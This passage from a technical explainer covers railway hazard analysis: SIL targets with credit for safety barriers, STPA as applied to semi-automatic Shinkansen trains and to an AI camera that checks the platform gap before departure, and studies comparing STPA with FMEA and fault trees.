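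An explicit estimate starts from the worst credible accident. If it could kill many people (catastrophic), the function may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous running. If it could kill at least one person but would affect very few (critical), the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both limits come from European regulation. The team added limits of 10⁻⁶ for accidents that cause only injuries and 10⁻⁵ for those that cause at most a minor injury.

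### Credit for safety barriers

The analysts set these initial rates assuming that nothing else would prevent the failure from causing an accident. Usually there is a safety barrier, a measure outside the analysed function that does prevent this. For each barrier, the analysts relax the tolerable rate by a factor that reflects how much protection it gives. Foreste and colleagues distinguish technical, human and physical barriers, and calculate the factor differently for each.

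The credit for a technical barrier, such as the door interlock, depends on how often it fails and how often someone tests it. Suppose an interlock fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and staff test it every 2,000 hours. A hidden fault then lasts about 1,000 hours on average before a test reveals it. The interlock is therefore out of action about 1% of the time, which would justify a factor of 100.

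More frequent inspection shortens the time a fault can last. *Safety allocations methodology for a new train* (2017) points out that this deals with random failures but not with systematic ones, which are built into the design. For example, if the barrier contains an AI model that cannot recognise people in dark coats, inspecting it more often will not correct the fault.

When a barrier depends on a person, such as an attendant who checks that a train is empty before it leaves service, the analysts consider the task, the working conditions and the level of stress. One proposed barrier against fire relies on passengers or staff to notice the flames and raise the alarm. The analysts accept it only if this is an "intuitive task with clear rules and good training", which Foreste and colleagues say would require clear pictograms, sufficient guidance and a good safety culture. It is hard to see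 how a railway could show that ordinary passengers have had good training.

A physical barrier is a circumstance that must be present for harm to occur. A train with its holding brake released rolls away only if the track slopes. If one platform in five sloped, this barrier would justify a factor of five.

### From barriers to a safety integrity level

Foreste and colleagues leave the factors themselves to a separate document on methods, so the ones in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose a function could cause a catastrophic accident, a technical barrier stops 99 out of 100 of its dangerous failures, and a person stops nine out of ten of the rest:

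10⁻⁹ × 100 × 10 = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

The reasoning is that only one failure in 1,000 gets past both barriers. A function that fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour therefore causes accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the original limit. The analysis then converts the relaxed rate into a SIL:

| Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Level |
|---|---|
| From 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 |
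| From 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |
| From 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| From 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ or more | Basic Integrity |

The function in the example needs only SIL 1. Without any barriers, it would need SIL 4. With the technical barrier alone, the tolerable rate would be 10⁻⁷ and the function would need SIL 2, so the person lowers the requirement by one level. This result is at the edge of the SIL 1 band. Few railways know their staff's error rates precisely enough to distinguish one failure in ten from one in nine, but at one in nine the tolerable rate becomes 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the function needs SIL 2.

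The starting rate matters just as much. The key to the project's hazard log, the spreadsheet in which the analysts recorded their work, gives 10⁻⁸ as the strictest starting rate, while the main text gives 10⁻⁹. The 10⁻⁸ is probably a mistake, since several functions have a final rate of 10⁻⁹. But if an analyst started from 10⁻⁸, the same two barriers would bring the function down to Basic Integrity, which is below the lowest SIL.

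A lower SIL saves a lot of money and time in development, so a project has a reason to be generous when it credits people with reducing risk. The attendant never receives a SIL, because the railway standard *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) does not allow engineers to assign one to a non-electronic function. The attendant's work appears in the calculation only as a factor that makes the software requirements less strict.

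### What the analysis found

The table below gives the final rates for some of the functions, with the levels that follow from the bands above.

| Function | Final rate per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Switch off the check that a driver is alert | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| Monitor doors and platform gap | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check departure conditions | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
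| Sound and supervise the horn | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Monitor the passenger alarm | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |

Monitoring the doors and the platform gap is the function closest to the departure check. If it fails, the train may move with a person stuck in a door or an obstacle in the gap. The analysis lists only one barrier for this function, the door interlock. The function's final rate equals the initial rate for a critical accident, which suggests that the analysts gave the interlock little or no credit. If so, they were right, because an interlock can show that the doors are closed and locked while a hand is still between them, as happened at Enfield Town.

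The processing module also has a separate function for checking departure conditions other than signals. Neither the list of hazards nor the tables of final rates include it, so they give designers no target for it. The analysts may have treated it as part of another function.

The most awkward result is that, by the final rates, seven of the driving module's 14 functions need a SIL. The module's designers had assumed that all of its functions could stay at Basic Integrity, so that it would also work on trains with drivers. Foreste and colleagues suggest documenting existing barriers, adding new ones, or having the processing module supervise the dangerous outputs.

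The final rates are also provisional because the analysis counts proposed barriers as well as existing ones. More than a dozen of the listed barriers do not exist yet, including one that would let passengers talk to the control centre. Every technical or human barrier also becomes a requirement on somebody outside the project, such as the train builder or the operator. If they reject a barrier, the analysts have to tighten the rate again.

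### Limits of the European analysis

Foreste and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. They worked only from the bottom up, from failures of individual functions to accidents. They had a technical specification of the software but no operational use cases describing how a railway intends to run the trains, so they could not fully analyse train coupling, evacuation or communication with passengers in an emergency. They left perception and remote driving to other teams, excluded sabotage, and assumed that every barrier, including the human ones, was fully independent of the software.

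Codes of practice presented another difficulty because they were written for trains with a human driver. Under European rules, a passenger alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it within ten seconds. The driver can override the braking, for example to get a burning train out of a tunnel. A driverless train could send the alarm to a control centre instead, but it may not have a connection everywhere on the line. If it braked automatically whenever nobody answered, it could stop inside the tunnel while on fire. The team left open whether the rule could change. The rule is the only barrier listed for the passenger alarm function, yet the function's final rate is at the level of Basic Integrity.

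Even a thorough analysis has no effect if designers do not act on it. An earlier European project had identified some of the problems with the driving module in version 0.3.0 of the specification. Its safety experts mostly just handed over their list of hazards, and some of the gaps remained in version 1.0.0.

### Hazards that belong to no single function

Failure-based analysis can reach well beyond a single component. When the European team studied fire, they found a problem by considering two functions and a tunnel together. A burning train has to keep moving until it reaches a safe place. Losing power is normally a safe failure because the train stops, but it is dangerous during a fire in a tunnel. The team therefore questioned whether the driving module, which controls traction, could stay at Basic Integrity.

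Some hazards are harder to find this way because nothing fails. Qi and colleagues note that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. Suppose the departure check's specification allows the model one second to report on an image, the attendant five seconds to give permission and the driver ten seconds to start the train. The train may then leave 16 seconds after the camera last showed an empty gap. A passenger who reaches for the door after 12 seconds is in danger, even though the model's report was correct and everyone acted in time. An FMEA has no row for this hazard, because every function met its specification and no function was meant to keep the driver's information up to date.

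A good team could still find the problem. In a HAZOP, they could write down the intention that the driver's information is never more than three seconds old, which would make 16 seconds a deviation. In a fault tree, they could include the late passenger as an ordinary event, like the person in the gap in the tree above. But someone has to think of the danger first, and a list of software functions is little help with that. Foreste and colleagues acknowledge that a complete analysis also needs to work from the top down, starting from the operation, because some hazards are not linked to any of the functions on their list.

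Barnatt and Jack see the same problem across the British railway, where engineers have traditionally analysed and approved systems one at a time and so miss behaviour that appears only when systems work together. Their example is data on a train's make-up and braking, which staff were still handling partly on paper in 2018. Once computers pass this data on automatically, staff have less time to catch a mistake before it affects a moving train. An ordinary business system could then become critical to safety without anyone having analysed it as such. Automatic train protection would be exposed to such mistakes, since the European team's confidence in it depends on correct input data.

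## Hazard analysis that starts from losses and control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works from the top down. Analysts first decide which losses an operation must avoid. They then look for commands, from people or machines, that could lead to those losses. Last, they examine individual parts to explain why a person or machine might give a dangerous command. STPA suits the departure check, where a train moves because one person gives another permission.

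### Accidents as inadequate control

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), treats safety as a problem of control. An operation is safe while it meets a set of constraints, such as the rule that a train must not move while someone is in the gap. Staff, software, managers and regulators all help to enforce the constraints, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. The model covers component failures, such as a broken brake, as well as a wrong software requirement, a manager's decision to shorten training, and two machines that each work as designed but cause harm together.

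Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, which disposes of waste gas. This kept the liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. Pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The protection system and the relief devices had worked as designed.

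The basic unit of the model is a control loop, in which a controller gives commands, or control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. It chooses commands using a decision rule and a process model, which is its picture of the current state of the process. In a person the process model is a mental model, and in software it is a set of stored values.

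The operators at Moerdijk added heat when the reactor was already too hot, which made sense given their mistaken mental model. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again.

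The idea of inadequate control is broad enough to fit almost any accident, so no accident could prove the model wrong. It is more useful to judge the model by whether it helps analysts find dangers early enough to prevent them. In practice, an STPA also cannot give a railway a failure rate to compare with a target such as 10⁻⁷ per hour, because Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by the probability of failures.

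### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method in a handbook for practitioners. It has four steps:

1. Analysts define the losses, such as the death of a passenger, and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint on the whole system.
2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. Commands point downwards and feedback points upwards.
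3. They go through every command in the diagram and identify the contexts in which it would be dangerous. The results are unsafe control actions.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could still end badly.

According to the MIT STAMP Workshop presentation *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), analysts must document the required results of each STPA sub-step.

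In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are for the attendant's permission to depart.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The attendant withholds permission while smoke fills the station |
| Giving the command | The attendant gives permission while a person is in the gap |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The attendant gives permission before the camera has checked the gap with the doors closed |
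| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The permission stays valid after someone has stepped into the gap |

The context makes these commands dangerous, since the attendant should usually give permission. The last row covers the earlier example of a train that leaves 16 seconds after the camera last showed an empty gap.

Each unsafe control action leads directly to a requirement, such as "the attendant must not give permission while a person is in the gap". The requirement alone helps little, because any competent attendant already knows it. Analysts learn more from the fourth step, where they look for reasons an attendant might break it anyway.

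*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) divides loss scenarios into four classes by where in the control loop the problem starts.

| Class | Where the trouble starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The controller has correct information but still gives an unsafe command |
| 2 | Feedback | The controller gives an unsafe command because its information is wrong, late or missing |
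| 3 | Control path | The controller acts safely, but an unsafe command reaches the process |
| 4 | Controlled process | No unsafe command reaches the process, but it behaves as if one had |

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how the classes help. During descent, the lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors in its feet briefly signalled a touchdown. The software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, begins with the controller class and looks for reasons why the software would shut down the engines while its touchdown input correctly showed the lander in the air. This leads to the simple requirement that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked that requirement, and a safety assessment based on fault trees and FMECA had overlooked it. Thomas already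 knew how the flight ended, so the example illustrates the technique but does not show that a team would have found the gap before launch.

Analysts can make a broad scenario specific by asking people who know the work why a controller would act that way. Thomas reports that this took less than 15 minutes on one real project. Analysts who need more rigour can examine the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation of feedback, operating mode and other inputs one by one. Thomas lists more than a dozen projects that used the four classes over eight years, and reports that all of them found scenarios that earlier work had missed. However, the classes take longer to teach. Thomas devised the classes, and the reported findings don't show how many scenarios the projects still missed.

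### Semi-automatic trains on the Tokaido Shinkansen

The Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, carried about 432,000 passengers a day in the 2023 financial year. Its operator, JR Central, plans to introduce semi-automatic (GoA2) trains around 2028. Drivers will stay in the cab and take over the train doors from the conductor, so two people, the driver and a platform attendant, will handle each departure instead of three. In the line's only recorded fatal accident, a train door caught a passenger during departure.

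*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation* (Suzuki, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, applied STPA to this plan. Suzuki worked out the operating procedures from public information, so the real ones may differ. JR Central supported Suzuki's studies financially, and Thomas supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent test of the method.

The automation has two parts. Automatic train control, which the line already uses, brakes any train that approaches or exceeds its speed limit. Automatic train operation, which is new, drives the train according to the timetable and recalculates its planned speed every 0.1 seconds. Both are conventional software that follows programmed rules rather than rules learned from data, so the problems Suzuki found can arise without AI.

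Suzuki defined two losses, harm to people and damage to the train or other objects, and six hazards:

1. The train is too close to another train or an obstacle.
2. The train leaves the track.
3. The train moves while a passenger is trapped in a train door.
4. The train moves while a passenger is between the platform doors and the train.
5. The train stops too far from its intended position.
6. In an emergency, the train does not stop where passengers can evacuate safely.

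The operation control centre is at the top of the control structure. It sets speed limits and stop signals through automatic train control, and gives urgent orders to the driver by radio. The platform attendant closes the platform doors, tells the driver when to close the train doors and gives permission to depart. The driver works the train doors, switches automatic driving on and off, and can brake by hand. Below the driver, automatic train control and automatic train operation both command the brakes, and automatic train operation also commands the motors.

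Tracing the feedback to each controller shows that protection against the fourth hazard depends almost entirely on the attendant. Before departure, the driver checks that the signal allows it, that the train doors are closed and that the attendant has given permission, but none of these checks gives the driver an independent view of the gap between the train and the platform doors. The interlock doesn't help either, because a child could stand between two closed sets of doors without triggering it. The attendant has a direct view, monitors and a sensor that gives an alert when someone is in the gap. The attendant can still press an emergency stop button after giving permission, but must first notice the child.

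Suzuki derived 59 unsafe control actions from 20 control actions. The driver accounts for 23 of them, the attendant for 12, the control centre for 11, the two automatic systems together for 12, and the train doors for one. An analysis of the automation alone would have left out more than three-quarters of the list, although these counts do not measure risk. The list is also incomplete. It omits the danger of withholding permission to depart, for example when a train is held beside a burning platform.

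Suzuki developed 11 scenarios in detail, and three of them show how differently control can break down.

In the first scenario, a small child is standing between the train and the platform doors. The attendant cannot see the child directly or on the monitor, but the gap sensor detects the child and sends an alert. Attendants could usually see whoever had set off the sensor before, so they have got used to disregarding alerts when they see nobody. The attendant ignores this alert and gives permission to depart. This is a controller scenario because the feedback was correct.

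Suzuki proposes requiring attendants to clear the alert with a command before they can give permission, and having them practise with cases where only the sensor reacts. The practice seems more valuable, because an attendant who has learned to ignore alerts can also learn to clear them without looking.

In another scenario, the control centre receives a report that something may be lying on the track. There is no time to set a signal, so it orders the driver by radio to slow to 70 km/h. At almost the same time, it receives another report that heavy rain has soaked the ground farther along the line, and it sets an automatic speed limit there. The driver sees the new limit on the display, mistakes it for the radio order, assumes that slowing the train by hand is no longer necessary, and passes through the first section too fast. Both orders were correct, but the driver confused them because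 they came so close together.

One proposed remedy is a rule that a spoken order stays in force until the control centre cancels it by radio. Another is for the control centre to follow every spoken order with a signal for the same section. The signal protects better because automatic train control would enforce the limit even if the driver misunderstood the order.

The third scenario develops over months. Drivers who stop trains by hand notice when they repeatedly have to brake harder than usual, and report that the brakes may be wearing out. The automatic system also brakes harder, but it gives no alert as long as the train stops within the permitted range. The wear continues unnoticed until braking harder can no longer compensate for it and the train overruns the platform. Suzuki recommends comparing expected with actual braking and alerting maintenance staff if they keep differing.

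The brakes do wear in this case, and an FMEA could easily include a row for that. The control analysis also shows why the wear could go unreported. Drivers had been monitoring the brakes by using them, and automating the stops would remove that feedback.

All 11 scenarios are predictions about a service that has not started, so the railway can't use them to work out how often each would occur. They are still specific enough to act on, and changes are cheaper before the equipment exists.

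### The departure check in full

Suppose a railway replaces the gap sensor with the AI camera from the departure check. The loss is a passenger's death or injury, and the hazard is a train moving while someone is between it and the platform doors. The unsafe control action is "the attendant gives departure permission while a person is in the gap". Each of the four scenario classes leads to different causes.

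**Controller.** The camera detects a child and the alert appears, but the attendant still gives permission. The Shinkansen scenario gives one reason, which an AI model can make worse. If 2% of 400 daily departures set off false alarms, the station's attendants would see about 2,900 false alerts a year, perhaps from reflections or luggage, and might see no real one for months. Examining each part of the controller suggests further reasons. The attendant may also be responsible for punctuality, or the control centre may be asking on the radio why the train is late. The attendant may think the alert refers to someone who has just stepped back.

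Feedback fails when a person is in the gap but the attendant receives no adequate warning. The model may miss a small child, or a hand if its training labels covered only whole bodies. The alert may arrive late, or dirt may cover the lens. The screen may still show the result for the previous train. A blank screen is ambiguous because it could mean that the gap is clear, the camera is still checking or the connection has dropped. Of these causes, a component test would normally reveal at most the model's misses.

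**Control path.** The attendant sees the person and withholds permission, but the driver receives something that looks like permission. This can happen even if the model makes no errors. The driver might mistake the attendant's wave to a passenger for the signal to leave. The handheld device might also lose its connection while sending permission for one train and deliver it when the next train is at the platform.

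**Controlled process.** The train moves even though no permission has reached the driver. The driver may see the doors-closed light and start the train out of habit, especially after hundreds of departures when permission followed the light within a second or two. On a sloping platform, the train could also roll if the driver released the brakes early.

The table turns these scenarios into requirements. The numbers are illustrative, and a real railway would have to justify its own.

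| Part | Requirement | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Misses at most 1 in 100 encounters, measured separately for adults, small children, and hands or feet | Feedback |
| Model | Gives false alarms at no more than 1 in 1,000 departures, at the same threshold | Controller |
| Model | Reports "no result" when dirt, darkness or fog takes the image outside the tested conditions | Feedback |
| Display | Shows "person", "clear" or "no result", never a blank screen, and removes "clear" after one second without a new result | Feedback |
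| Display | Shows the image and the door number with each alert | Controller |
| Training | Attendants practise with alerts for people whom they cannot see from where they stand | Controller |
| Training | Drivers start only on an electronic permission, never on a gesture | Control path, controlled process |
| Interlock | Blocks permission during "person" or "no result" until the attendant has checked the gap and cleared the block | Controller, feedback |
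| Interlock | Cuts power and holds the brakes unless the train has its own permission from the last five seconds | Control path, controlled process |

Only three of the nine requirements concern the model, and they are more exact than "detect a person between train and platform". Under the first, hands count, and good results for adults cannot make up for poor results for children. To show that the model meets this requirement, the supplier needs 900 encounters without a failure by the 3/n rule, 300 for each of the three groups.

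The false alarm requirement concerns the attendant's behaviour as well as delays. At one false alarm per 1,000 departures, the station would have one every two or three days instead of eight a day, and attendants would have more reason to take each alert seriously. The limits on false alarms and missed people must apply at the same threshold, or the supplier could meet the false alarm limit by letting the model miss more people.

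The last interlock requirement also limits how long a permission stays valid, but a passenger could still reach into the gap within those five seconds. The railway could require the interlock to withdraw permission whenever the camera detects someone before the train moves.

These measures create new commands, which the analysts must also examine. Suzuki likewise calls for an updated analysis whenever designers adopt a recommendation. For example, the new interlock could hold a train at a platform during a fire because smoke prevents the camera from giving a result. The railway would therefore need an override, but someone in a hurry might use it while a child was in the gap. Logging every use and requiring the control centre to confirm it would make that less likely, but would add some delay in a real emergency.

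*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software with machine-learning parts, also treats new controllers as a possible result of the fourth step. For instance, if pilots are unreliable at judging distances, designers may add an automatic warning. In the departure check, the interlock adds a controller and also changes the role of the AI model, which used to inform the attendant and can now prevent the train from leaving.

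### What AI adds to the analysis

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) address such changes of role in PHASE, a guideline that adapts STPA to AI systems. They developed it by analysing three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that adjusts insulin doses, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards.

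PHASE changes each of the four steps:

- In the first step, analysts consider a wider range of losses, including privacy and loss of reputation. They draw the system boundary around the processes of developing and using the model, because developers control the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns.
- In the second, they allow a part to be a controller in one context and a controlled process in another.
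- In the third, they look for unsafe actions by developers and organisations as well as in operation, such as choosing the wrong data or failing to pass on a safety requirement.
- In the fourth, they add scenarios in which the model's capabilities or uses change faster than the safeguards around it.

The sepsis warning shows why the second change matters. Formally, the model only advises and a doctor decides. But if the hospital requires doctors to use the system, the model constrains what they do and in effect acts as a controller. The same could happen in the departure check without any change to the software. If managers disciplined attendants who overrode the camera, attendants would soon treat its output as an order. The analysts would then have to ask what happens when the model reports a clear platform but the attendant can see that it isn't clear.

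Rismani and colleagues describe loss scenarios from changing capabilities as unique to AI. That seems too strong, since the catalyst at Moerdijk also changed over time while everyone relied on an old test. But AI makes such changes easier and more frequent. A supplier could retrain the camera's model overnight to reduce false alarms and send it to every station by morning. A railway could also start using the camera to decide when the doors should close, although engineers had tested it with the doors already closed. Either change could invalidate the original analysis.

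The three cases illustrate PHASE more than they test it. The lead author carried out the analyses and wrote the guideline from that experience, with feedback from colleagues and a pilot study. The cases do not show whether another team using the same guideline would find the same hazards.

PHASE largely treats the model as a black box. DeepSTPA, introduced by Qi, Dong and colleagues in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), tries to analyse what is inside it. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and counted only two that analysed development as well as operation and none that analysed the parts of a learned model separately.

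DeepSTPA fills the first gap by adding control loops for preparing data, training the model and evaluating it. It treats developers as controllers and their decisions as control actions. The main example is a car's emergency braking system that learned by trial and error in simulation, earning a numerical reward for good behaviour. One unsafe control action occurs when a developer forgets to include one of the system's goals in the reward. The trained system may then brake wrongly, even though its hardware is sound and its program runs exactly as trained.

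The same approach extends the analysis of the departure check to people who never visit the platform. The labelling team gives an unsafe command if it leaves hands unmarked, and so does the supplier if it releases a retrained model without repeating the tests on children. Drawing these loops also shows where feedback is needed. Attendants will be the first to notice that the new version gives more false alarms at dusk, but the supplier can correct this only if someone reports it.

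DeepSTPA then divides the model itself into layers, the successive stages of calculation between image and output. One unsafe control action at this level involves a layer that scans the image through a small window. If the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big, the layer may lose information the system needs.

This part is less convincing. The window size is a design setting, and whether it is too large depends on the rest of the network, so engineers would still have to measure the miss rate. Some of the requirements, such as adding more varied training data, are good practice but don't specify how much is enough. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but also as more complex and time-consuming. A railway with a limited budget would probably gain more from analysing the labelling and release of the model than from analysing its layers.

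An AI perception error can also start a chain of unsafe commands that continues through the human meant to act as a safeguard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. The perception software helps decide whether a road qualifies. If it wrongly accepts one, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs someone to steer.

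Abbaspour and colleagues first applied the car industry's usual analysis of malfunctions. They gave this hazard the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for a Level 2 car. They then analyzed dangers that arise without a malfunction and found that the same event could cause severe injuries. They traced one possible cause to a hidden problem in the model's training and recommended that the car use different kinds of sensing to confirm that the road is suitable.

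They say STPA can cover both kinds of danger, but they used other methods for this case. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is "the automation permits hands-off driving on a road that needs manual steering", and the wrong perception result is a feedback scenario. The control structure also exposes a problem with the low rating, which depends on the driver keeping control even though the dangerous command tells the driver it is safe to let go.

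## How the methods compare

Supporters of STPA say it finds hazards that FMEA and fault trees miss, particularly those involving software, people and the connections between parts. Researchers can test this by applying the methods to the same system. The evidence so far suggests that each method finds some hazards the others miss.

### FMEA and STPA on the same car

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which monitors the road with radar and a camera, warns the driver of a likely crash, and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, with 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without seeing the STPA results. None of the researchers had invented either method. They did not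 time the work precisely, but estimated that the two analyses took about the same amount of time.

FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 as common to both, nine as unique to STPA and eight as unique to FMEA. In their hazard-by-hazard matching, however, two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so FMEA missed 11 of the 22 STPA hazards and STPA missed eight of the 21 FMEA hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as late or lost messages between parts. The researchers conclude that the methods complement each other.

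The study provides little evidence about operators, because neither analysis found any hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. That explanation is only partly convincing, since a driver who presses the brake during automatic braking switches the system off for that encounter. An analyst might have asked what happens if the driver presses too lightly. The study also had only one analyst per method, so the method's effect cannot be separated from the analyst's.

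### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees using 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then counted the software safety requirements each method produced.

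| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements, so it produced slightly more requirements per minute. The STPA groups used almost all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

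However, the shares in the first column add up to 100%. They would add up to more than 100% if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total, so the researchers probably counted such duplicates separately. The figures therefore show which method produced the longest list, but not what each method missed. They also count trivial and vital requirements equally.

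Neither researcher invented STPA, but Abdulkhaleq wrote a dissertation on building it into software development. The students did not know what the experiment was meant to show, which reduces the risk of bias. But they were beginners, so experienced engineers might get different results.

### Comparisons on real projects

According to Sulaman and colleagues, people who had helped develop STPA made the earlier comparisons of it with FMEA and similar methods. In one, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA identified every cause in the existing fault trees and added others in software and system design. In another, on a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean, it produced 19 safety requirements that were in neither of two official documents. The additions matter because these were real systems with professional safety analyses. But a second team would probably have added something with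 any method, and these comparisons don't show how much a second fault tree analysis would have found.

A blind test avoids some of these problems. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe one that the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, ran on a nuclear plant's emergency cooling system. The institute tested which of several methods could identify an accident. It concluded from its wider research on digital controls in nuclear plants that no single method was adequate.

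STPA has also done well in less formal trials. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops in which 59 staff of the US nuclear regulator used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this was not a neutral trial. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could go wrong.

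On this evidence, a railway has good reason to use STPA in addition to FMEA rather than in place of it. The case is less certain for an AI camera, because neither the car study nor the student experiment examined errors that a model learns from its training data.

### Knowing when to stop

An FMEA ends when the team has filled in a row for every failure mode on its list, though the list may be incomplete. STPA has no equally clear end. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the platform is crowded, combine into 1,024 situations, and 20 combine into more than a million. Harel also argues that engineers cannot foresee every dangerous command at the design stage, and proposes an extension of STPA that checks assumptions while the system is running.

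In practice, analysts do not work through every combination. Suzuki's study of the Shinkansen had 20 control actions, each of which could be unsafe in four ways, making 80 cases to consider. The later search for causes is open-ended, because each unsafe control action can have many. Suzuki found 59 unsafe control actions but developed only 11 scenarios in detail.

One reasonable rule, which Sulaman and colleagues report from earlier work on STPA, is to stop looking for causes once the team has an effective remedy. If an interlock reliably holds the train until it has permission to start, the team still needs to examine how the interlock could fail, but it doesn't need to list every reason a driver might start too early.

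No stopping rule can show that a list of hazards is complete. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how ISO 21448, a car industry standard, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers can count the known hazardous scenarios, but no method can determine how many unknown ones remain.

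### Who does the analysis, and who acts on it

The quality of an STPA depends heavily on the people who do it. Staff at the nuclear regulator raised this concern after their training. They had no criteria for judging whether an analyst was competent or whether a finished analysis was good enough. Thomas and colleagues recommend an experienced facilitator and a team with varied expertise, and mention a full 80-hour training course. FMEA and HAZOP also depend on their analysts, but many more engineers already know these methods.

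An STPA can also go wrong at the start, when the team draws the control structure. Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025) point out in *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems* that the analysis is only as good as this diagram. For example, if it omits a radio link, the team will probably never examine the orders that travel over that link. They drew a control structure for semi-automatic trains on European main lines from regulations, technical specifications and earlier research, to give future analysts a better starting point.

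Their diagram also shows why one team may be unable to act on the results. Traffic dispatchers work for the company that runs the track, while drivers and their supervisors work for the company that runs the trains. In the Shinkansen scenario where a driver confused two speed orders, one remedy changed how the control centre issues orders and another changed the rules for drivers. On a European main line, two companies would have to agree on these remedies.

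It is better to keep the analysis wide in scope and give every requirement a named owner. Narrowing it to what one team controls would make it easier to act on, but would hide problems that extend beyond that team. Failure-based analysis also needs named owners, since the European project on driverless trains relied on barriers that other organisations would have to build.

### Adding probabilities

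STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so a railway cannot use it to determine which of two remedies would prevent more accidents. FMEA often includes a ranking. In the car study, the FMEA analyst scored severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied them. The resulting score is convenient but can mislead. One hazard that only the FMEA found was an attacker impersonating a measuring device. The analyst gave it the highest severity but the lowest probability, for a score of 15 out of a possible 125. An attacker chooses when to act, so a low probability based on ordinary operation is weak evidence that an attack is unlikely.

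Engineers can also combine STPA with probabilistic methods. *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) does this for digital safety equipment in nuclear plants. Another approach from the nuclear industry is to find unsafe control actions with STPA and add them to a fault tree as events.

The earlier fault tree for the departure check illustrates the benefit. It gave a probability of 1.5 in a million that a train would start with a person in the gap, but it covered only cases where no alert reached the attendant in time. STPA adds the attendant who receives a correct alert and dismisses it. Suppose this happens once in 100 alerts and the driver relies on the attendant's permission. The new branch then contributes:

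0.001 × 0.985 × 0.01 ≈ 10 in a million departures.

The total rises to about 11 in a million, and most of the risk now comes from a scenario that STPA found and the original fault tree lacked. Adding the scenario to the tree showed how much it mattered. The least reliable number is the one in 100, which is invented here. A railway could estimate it by staging alerts during training, although attendants may be more careful when they know someone is watching.

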